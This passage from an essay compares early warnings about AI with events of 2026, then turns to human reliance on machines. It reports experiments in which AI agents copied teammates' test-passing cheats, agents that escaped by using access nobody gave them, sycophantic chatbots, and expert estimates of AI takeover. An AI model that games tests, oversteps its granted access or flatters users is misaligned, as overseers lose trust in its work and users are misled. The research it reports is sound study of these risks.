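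|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, with a note that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had checked, and almost always rejected | 34% |
| A new problem with an empty record, after seeing an accepted cheat on the previous one | 70% |

On that new problem, 32 percent of the agents whose first record had been empty also cheated, so having seen a cheat roughly doubled the rate. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but rejected cheats stayed in the record, where other agents could read and copy them.

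Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

The agents may have copied the cheat because they took its acceptance as permission. An employee who saw the boss approve a forbidden shortcut might also conclude that the rule no longer applied. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 percent to 68 percent. Most agents still cheated, so permission cannot fully explain the copying. They may also have copied the cheat because it was the only working example of code that passed.

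Some of the results are reassuring. When a team had one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one honest agent posted a warning, 12 cheated, and after two warnings, 2 did. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The tasks were artificial, since every one had a flaw that made honest success impossible, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

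Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that would be accepted, it reported the faulty test instead. This bears on Vinge's argument that safe machines would lose out to more capable, dangerous ones, because a leading model kept to a rule that its competitors broke, with no sign that this made it less capable. But this is only one rule, and Vaid mentions another team's finding that an earlier Claude model copied such cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

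The experiments also suggest that testing a model alone, as developers mostly do, can miss cheating, because a model that rarely cheats alone may cheat nearly every time among other models. Moravec looked forward to robots passing useful skills to one another over the net, but he did not consider that they could pass on bad habits the same way.

### Hacking and disease

Joy feared that knowledge alone would let individuals and small groups kill on a huge scale. The closest parallel so far is hacking, where the damage has been to computers. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its model Claude Mythos had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of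 the trend, but was unsure how much the model helped in finding them.

Anthropic at first kept Mythos from the public and gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their software. This was a small version of Joy's relinquishment, combined with the kind of defence Moravec had in mind at Stanford. It also gave defenders a head start, which was not part of Moravec's analogy with immune systems. The head start was short, since two months later Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

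A company can withhold a model only as long as it controls it. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Other developers publish their models for anyone to download, and these are catching up with the best private ones. Joy was right that such technology is much easier to copy than uranium. He was less right about how people would create it, since the leading models come from a few companies with enormous data centres. Governments therefore have places to inspect, at least for models that nobody has yet stolen or published.

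The evidence on disease is thinner. Nobody is known to have released a pathogen designed with AI. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. This precaution did not show that anyone could do so. A year later Amodei wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" those from hacking. Someone with good instructions would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, so Joy's phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" describes hacking more accurately than disease.

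Joy thought in 2000 that the breakthrough leading to the self-copying nanomachines of the "gray goo" scenario was likely within 20 years. It had still not come by the end of 2026.

### Politics instead of war

De Garis predicted that people would eventually kill one another by the billion over whether to build superior machines. So far the conflict has consisted of petitions, essays, lawsuits and bills. By July 2026 the push for a moratorium on new data centres was going mainstream among House Democrats, according to Guggenheim (2026) in *AI & Tech Brief*. The closest thing to a Terran law is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September and which has not passed. It would outlaw superintelligent machines, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026).

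The sides do not match de Garis's camps very well. He expected the builders to see their work as a sacred duty and everyone else to try to stop them. In 2026 several leading builders asked for a brake on AI, and President Trump, who was not a builder, refused. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) describes the dispute as a contest for the power to regulate, inspect and halt AI. Trump's main worry was that China would win, and he did not argue that machines should take over from humans.

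The part of de Garis's scenario that looks most familiar is his expectation that military rivalry would defeat any ban. Fear of China is now one of the main American arguments against slowing AI development. That rivalry could contribute to a war, but it would be a war between states over an advantage, whereas de Garis predicted a war over whether humanity should have successors. He set that war later in the century, when the machines would be close enough to frighten people, so the fact that it has not happened by 2026 does not refute him.

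Vinge's more modest prediction about public opinion has come true. He wrote that the Singularity would loom larger and larger over human affairs "till the notion becomes a commonplace".

### How likely experts think a takeover is

In November 2026, Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, told the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems with their own goals would "call the shots", and that anyone trying to stop them would have about as much success as one person resisting the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

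A week later, Christiano put the risk of a takeover in the next year closer to 10 percent than 1 percent. He also gave superintelligence about a one in three chance of arriving within a year unless the industry slowed down. If a takeover would require superintelligence, these figures imply about a 30 percent chance that a superintelligent machine would take over. A reader who thinks superintelligence is much further off can therefore reject the 10 percent estimate and still agree with Christiano about how dangerous superintelligence would be.

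Christiano had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. He wanted companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft, which he thought would take months, perhaps as long as a year. He admitted that few people shared this view. His forecast will be hard to score because a peaceful 2027 would be the most likely outcome even if he was exactly right.

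Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said at the lectures that superintelligence was closer than he had believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control, but he gave no number. He compared the task to asking a five-year-old to supervise a tough adult, and Field quotes him as saying that nature offers "not many examples" of less intelligent systems controlling more intelligent ones. This is close to Vinge's remark about rabbits and chimpanzees, and it has the same weakness, since people design these machines and rabbits did not design people. The argument is stronger than it was in 1993, however, because the designers now admit that they cannot reliably choose their machines' goals.

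Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). He judged current models low-risk, which fits his estimate if most of the danger comes from later ones.

These individuals work on the problem and may do so because it worries them, but surveys reach a wider group. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance of such an outcome at 10 percent or more. The answers date from late 2023, before any of the events described here, and most of the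 researchers contacted did not reply.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) give the sceptics' case in *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish what a machine can do from the power people let it have, and argue that ordinary safety engineering, such as monitoring and strict limits on access, can keep people in charge of very capable systems. This answers Warwick, who treated intelligence and domination as nearly the same thing. The July escape is a difficulty for their argument, because the agents used access that nobody had given them. But they could fairly reply that it was an ordinary security failure, and that the company was able to pause its training afterwards.

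Other sceptics doubt the motives of the people giving the warnings. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Amodei's fears conveniently hurt his competitors, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that his call for mandatory testing would revive that accusation. A rich company can afford rules that would ruin a small one, but a warning that benefits the company can still be true. Self-interest is also a poor explanation for Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He left the industry in September, accusing them of "gambling with our lives", as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported.

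### What the early warnings missed

The writers of the 1990s mostly imagined machine minds that would be alien to people. Vinge even hoped that a machine built from scratch, without human ancestry, might be kinder than an enhanced human. Developers did not build the machines of 2026 from scratch in that sense. They trained them on an immense amount of human writing, and then on people's ratings. Vaid points out that such models reproduce some human habits, including conformity to a group. The agents that copied accepted cheats behaved much like people who see others break a rule and get away with it, and the agent that invented a supporter did something people have long done.

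De Garis thought that machines redesigning themselves would have no standard except survival. In practice, people set the standard by training machines on ratings and test scores. This creates another problem, because a machine can learn to score well without doing what people wanted.

The early writers also paid little attention to customers. Warwick worried about defence networks, Joy about terrorists and Moravec about factories in space, but companies now sell the most capable machines of 2026 to the public by subscription. Vinge understood that commercial advantage would drive development, but he did not foresee that subscribers would go to court because a slowdown might make their chatbots less useful, or how many people's savings would depend on the technology. A politician who wants to slow AI down now has to consider pensions as well as China. Axios reported that roughly 40 percent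 of the US stock market's value was tied to expectations about AI, and that a record third of American wealth was in those shares.

The writers were also too quick to expect that no one would survive the first serious accident. Joy worried about disasters that would leave nobody to protest afterwards. The break-in at Hugging Face was closer to Three Mile Island, a frightening failure with limited damage. The break-in led to a pause in training and an independent investigation, which is how Brown and Duguid had said societies respond to dangerous technology. But the agents escaped again two months later, after OpenAI had improved its security.

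## How dependent on machines have people become?

OpenAI could pause its training in 2026 because nobody needed the unfinished models to buy food or heat a house. Kaczynski's argument was about machines that people dare not switch off. Many ordinary computers had been too important to switch off for decades, so there is plenty of evidence about what happens when they fail.

A city's dependence on its payment system differs from that of a doctor who sees less without a computer's help, or of someone who feels lost without a chatbot. Machines also depend on people, and that dependence could shrink while people's dependence on machines grows.

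### The year 2000 problem

The 1990s ended with a test of society's reliance on computers. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so many programs would treat 2000 as 1900. People feared power cuts, bank failures and grounded aircraft. Edward Yardeni, an economist at Deutsche Bank, at one point put the chance of a global recession at 70 percent.

The consultancy Gartner estimated that repairing the Y2K bug would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide, or $50 to $100 for every person alive. On 1 January 2000 the power stayed on, and the predicted recession did not follow. But the Pentagon could not process data from some of its spy satellites for several hours. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and 154 of them received incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

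Sceptics pointed out that Italy and Russia had spent far less than other countries on fixing the Year 2000 bug and had come through about as well. This suggests that other countries wasted some of their money. It doesn't show that the danger was imaginary, because software makers had sent corrected programs to customers everywhere, and countries with fewer computers had less to go wrong.

Organisations could repair their systems because they had years of warning and could still find people who understood the old programs. Some hired retired programmers who knew COBOL, a business programming language from 1959. The fault would have been much more dangerous without those people.

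### One faulty update

On 19 July 2024, without warning, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that made Windows computers crash and fail to restart. Microsoft estimated that the update disabled 8.5 million machines, less than one percent of those running Windows. But they included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they had been monitoring. The insurer Parametrix estimated the largest American companies' direct losses at $5.4 billion.

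CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers manually, and it took about ten days to get nearly all of them working. In the meantime, some airline staff in India wrote boarding passes by hand.

The outage supports the claim that modern societies cannot manage for long without computers. It gives less support to Kaczynski's claim that turning machines off would be suicidal. People coped for several days, at considerable expense, partly because the electricity stayed on and most computers still worked. A much longer or wider failure could kill many people, but one outage of this size is weak evidence of how likely that is.

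### Who uses AI, and how much

Reliance on AI is more recent and varies much more from person to person. In the third quarter of 2026, 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16 percent used it daily, according to Kemp's Gallup report *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* put the previous quarter's figures at 52 and 15 percent, so use was growing slowly. Frequent users said they spent less time searching and writing, though most reported no change in mental effort.

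A small group of workers gets most of the time savings from AI. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a survey of 38,375 American adults, 55 percent of workers did not use AI for their jobs even once a month. Nine percent said it saved them eight or more hours a week, and this group accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. If AI stopped working, they would lose the equivalent of at least one working day a week. Most employees would hardly notice in their own work, though they might feel the effects indirectly, through companies whose staff rely on AI.

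### Do doctors lose their skill?

The best-known evidence that people lose skills comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help with colonoscopies. Doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that nineteen experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. The drop of six percentage points could be as small as 1.6 or as large as 10.5. The study did not randomly assign patients to have the AI, so the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas.

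A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The researchers counted the patients in whom a doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
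|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

In the Norwegian study, the only statistically significant change was a rise in polyp detection among less experienced doctors while they had the AI. Once experienced doctors no longer had it, their odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times the original odds (plausible range 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). A loss as large as the central Polish estimate is therefore unlikely for the experienced Norwegian doctors, but a smaller loss would fit both studies.

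Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have come to rely on the AI, since it did not help them find more polyps. If so, the trial was a weak test of what happens to doctors who do rely on it.

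Doctors can also train with AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that trainees who learned with AI later did better colonoscopies on their own, though the study covered only six doctors.

Any loss must be weighed against what patients gain when doctors use AI. Randomised trials have consistently found that it helps doctors detect more adenomas, according to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, although nobody yet knows whether fewer patients die of cancer as a result. If AI raised detection by six percentage points when doctors used it and lowered it by six when they did not, patients as a whole would gain as long as doctors used it in more than half of colonoscopies. Patients at clinics where it was missing or broken would be worse off.

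### Do students fail to learn?

The most widely reported study of AI and thinking is much weaker evidence than the colonoscopy research. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people to write essays in three sessions over several months. A third used a chatbot, a third used a search engine and a third had no help. Scalp electrodes showed that connectivity, a measure of coordinated activity between brain regions, was weakest in the chatbot users. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting them. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session and swapped conditions, and the former chatbot users still showed reduced connectivity when they wrote without help.

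In their comment on the MIT essay study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that a reliable version would need about 159 participants. They also noted that weaker brain connectivity could reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation. People who used a search engine quoted their essays as well as those who had no help, which counts against the idea that using any outside tool builds up a mental debt. The trouble others had with quoting also has a simple explanation, which is that it is hard to remember a sentence you did not write.

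Later experiments measured learning more directly. Bergh and Vassar gave students three programming tasks and tested what they remembered (*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, 2026). *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a trial in which Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software developers learn something new with or without AI. In the largest experiments, Liu, Christian and colleagues gave adults fraction problems and let half of them consult a chatbot that already had the answers, then took it away without warning and set three more problems (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026).

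| Experiment | People analysed | Later result without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bergh and Vassar | 55 students | AI group recalled 39% after 48 hours, the others 52% |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 developers | AI group scored 17% lower |
| Liu and colleagues, first experiment | 305 adults | AI group solved 57%, the others 74% |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 585 adults | AI group solved 71%, the others 77% |

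In the fraction experiments, the gap between the groups shrank from 17 points in the first to 6 in the second, after the researchers corrected a flaw in how they excluded people. The first experiment excluded anyone who could not solve at least three of the early problems. But people who were weak at fractions could pass that check with a chatbot's help, so more of them stayed in the AI group. The second experiment used a test without AI to decide whom to exclude. People in the AI group also skipped more problems in both experiments, but the difference in the second was small enough to be due to chance.

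How people used the chatbot seems to matter a lot. In the second experiment, those who mostly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people who never had the chatbot. This comparison is less reliable because people chose how to use the chatbot, and those who asked for hints may have been more eager to learn.

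These experiments mostly show people failing to learn, rather than losing skills they already had. The programming students forgot almost nothing between the first test and the second, two days later. Those with ChatGPT had learned less to begin with, although they had written better programs (89 percent against 69). That result may suit an employer who needs a program quickly, but it is bad for a student who is supposed to become a programmer.

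The same pattern may be appearing outside laboratories. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares mathematics problems that are easy for chatbots with problems that are hard for them. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, students' odds of answering the easy kind correctly in supervised tests fell by about 25 percent relative to the hard kind. A fall of that size would reduce a 70 percent chance of a right answer to about 64 percent. The true fall could be anywhere from 2 to 44 percent, and other changes in schools may have contributed.

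Despite these losses, people can also do things with machines that they could not do before. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 36.9 percent described using AI for work that had been beyond their reach. This is the amplification Vinge hoped for, though the respondents work for a company that sells AI. A developer who can work in an unfamiliar programming language only with a chatbot's help has gained an ability but depends on the chatbot to use it.

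### Emotional reliance

People can also come to rely on a chatbot for company. In the largest early trial, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks in 2025, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who chose to spend more time with it ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and saw less of other people. Since the researchers did not control how long people talked, loneliness may have led to the heavy use.

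Other experiments found a benefit. De Freitas and colleagues reported that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. But their longest experiment lasted only a week, so it could not rule out that a companion relieves loneliness each day yet leaves its user with fewer friends after a year.

Flattery may make people more dependent on chatbots. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2026), Cheng and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot about a real quarrel in their lives. Those whose chatbot flattered them became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. Companies that want customers to return therefore have a reason to make chatbots that flatter, even if this harms the customers.

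OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. That August, the company had withdrawn a model that many users were fond of, and their protests led it to restore the model for paying customers within days. Unlike Otto with his notebook, those users were relying on something that a company could change or remove overnight.

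### What machines still need from people

Machines now depend less on people for their software than for their hardware. Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). That figure understates people's contribution, because somebody still has to decide what the code should do. But Vaccari and Barnet's claim that machines cannot design themselves is much less true of programs than it was in 2009.

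Training a large model also requires less human attention than one might expect. When Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors, the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Software handled nearly all of these interruptions, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. Most of the interruptions came from hardware faults, though, and software cannot physically replace a broken part.

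Making the processors takes far more human work. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the advanced ones, has more than 80,000 employees. It relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, each with about 100,000 parts from suppliers around the world. Other people mine the metals, put up the buildings and keep the power stations running. If everyone stopped work, most data centres would probably shut down within days or weeks.

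Developers still use people to teach their models. In 2023 *Time* reported that Kenyan workers had labelled abusive text for OpenAI for less than $2 an hour. By late 2025 much of the demand was for experts. Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and others to write and grade training material, said it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. Developers need fewer experts in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

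Butler expected machines to treat people well because they would need people to repair them and build new ones. That reason therefore still holds in 2026, but it protects people in general less than it seems to. A machine, or a company that owned one, would need the engineers at ASML and the crew at the power station, but not most other people.

### Can people take decisions back?

People have handed many decisions over to machines, as Kaczynski expected. Programs approve or refuse card payments in a fraction of a second, which no bank could hire enough staff to do. They also make many stock exchange trades. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Regulators then introduced automatic trading pauses for any share whose price moves too far too fast. People could not go back to making every trade themselves, but they could still change the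 rules under which programs trade.

Two government schemes, neither of which used AI in the modern sense, show that some automated decisions are easier to reverse than others. In August 2020, with school exams cancelled because of the pandemic, England's exams regulator set grades with a formula that lowered about 40 percent of teachers' assessments. Students protested, and the government dropped the formula four days after it published the results. Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which wrongly calculated that welfare recipients owed money, lasted about four years before the government agreed to refund A$721 million.

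The English students all got their results on the same morning, so they could see that something was wrong, and their teachers' grades were ready as a replacement. The Australians each received a separate letter and had to prove that the computer was wrong. So Kaczynski was wrong that people lose control simply because a machine makes the decisions. The danger is greater when errors reach people separately and nobody has kept another way of deciding.

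AI-written software is a harder case. Anthropic's engineers could go back to writing code by hand, but the company would fall behind its competitors. Somebody has to check what Claude writes, and Shen and Tamkin's trial suggests that developers who learn with AI may be less able to do that. If the next generation of engineers cannot judge the code, the company will have no practical way to return to writing it by hand. As of 2026, this is the closest match to Kaczynski's argument, and it involves one of the technologies he had in mind, since the code helps build the next model.

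### The dispute of November 2026

The question became a public dispute on 25 November. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, if it could do so safely. They argued that once AI is demonstrably better than people at preventing disasters or curing diseases, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. They compared handing over authority to giving up driving once driverless cars are safer.

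Mills also collected remarks by Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people. But he also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future, though neither he nor Wang named Anthropic.

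Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), a Newsweek article, reports that he compared government by AI to autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it were more efficient. He accused Axios, which stood by its report, of confusing AI that governs a society with AI that completes a task, such as designing a cancer drug. He also said companies might have to slow down or stop if automation threatened severe job losses, or if AI was building its successors without enough human supervision.

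He accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they talked about human control while building much the same products. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*. The charge is partly fair, because Meta and OpenAI also sell systems that do more and more work without supervision, but the executives' objection to handing control to machines could still be right even if it is hypocritical.

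Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is useful, because a country could let AI drive its cars without letting it write its laws. But the distinction does not answer Kaczynski, who thought people would lose control through a long series of sensible decisions about tasks. It is also hard to apply to Amodei's own example of AI distributing resources, which sounds a lot like governing. Amodei's remark about accepting worse decisions is a better answer, because accepting them would stop the loss of control where Kaczynski thought it began. However, a company or army that accepts worse decisions may lose to one that does not.

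No executive in the dispute publicly defended giving up democratic control, but Kaczynski never claimed that anyone would choose that outcome. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, similarly fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. People could then keep all their formal powers to overrule the machines without knowing when to use them.

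### When reliance becomes harmful

Hardly anyone in 2026 can work out a square root by hand, but this loss of skill does no harm because calculators are cheap, many companies make them, and a user can check an answer by multiplying it by itself. Reliance on a machine becomes harmful when people can no longer tell whether it is wrong, when they have no substitute if it fails, or when its owner can exploit their need for it. Emotional reliance also becomes harmful if it crowds out friendships the user would rather have kept.

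A doctor who finds fewer adenomas without AI is in a worse position than someone who cannot do long division, because a missed growth may go unnoticed for years. Clinics could check whether doctors are losing this skill by having them do some colonoscopies without AI and recording what they find. The US aviation regulator recommended a similar practice in 2013, when it urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often because overusing the autopilot could weaken the skills they would need in an emergency.

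Learners may be able to keep much of the benefit of AI by coming up with their own ideas before they use it. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) describes an experiment by Wong and Qiu (2026) in which people who used ChatGPT freely were more creative while they had it but lost the advantage when they worked alone. Those who first came up with their own ideas and then used ChatGPT to improve them did best on the later task without it.
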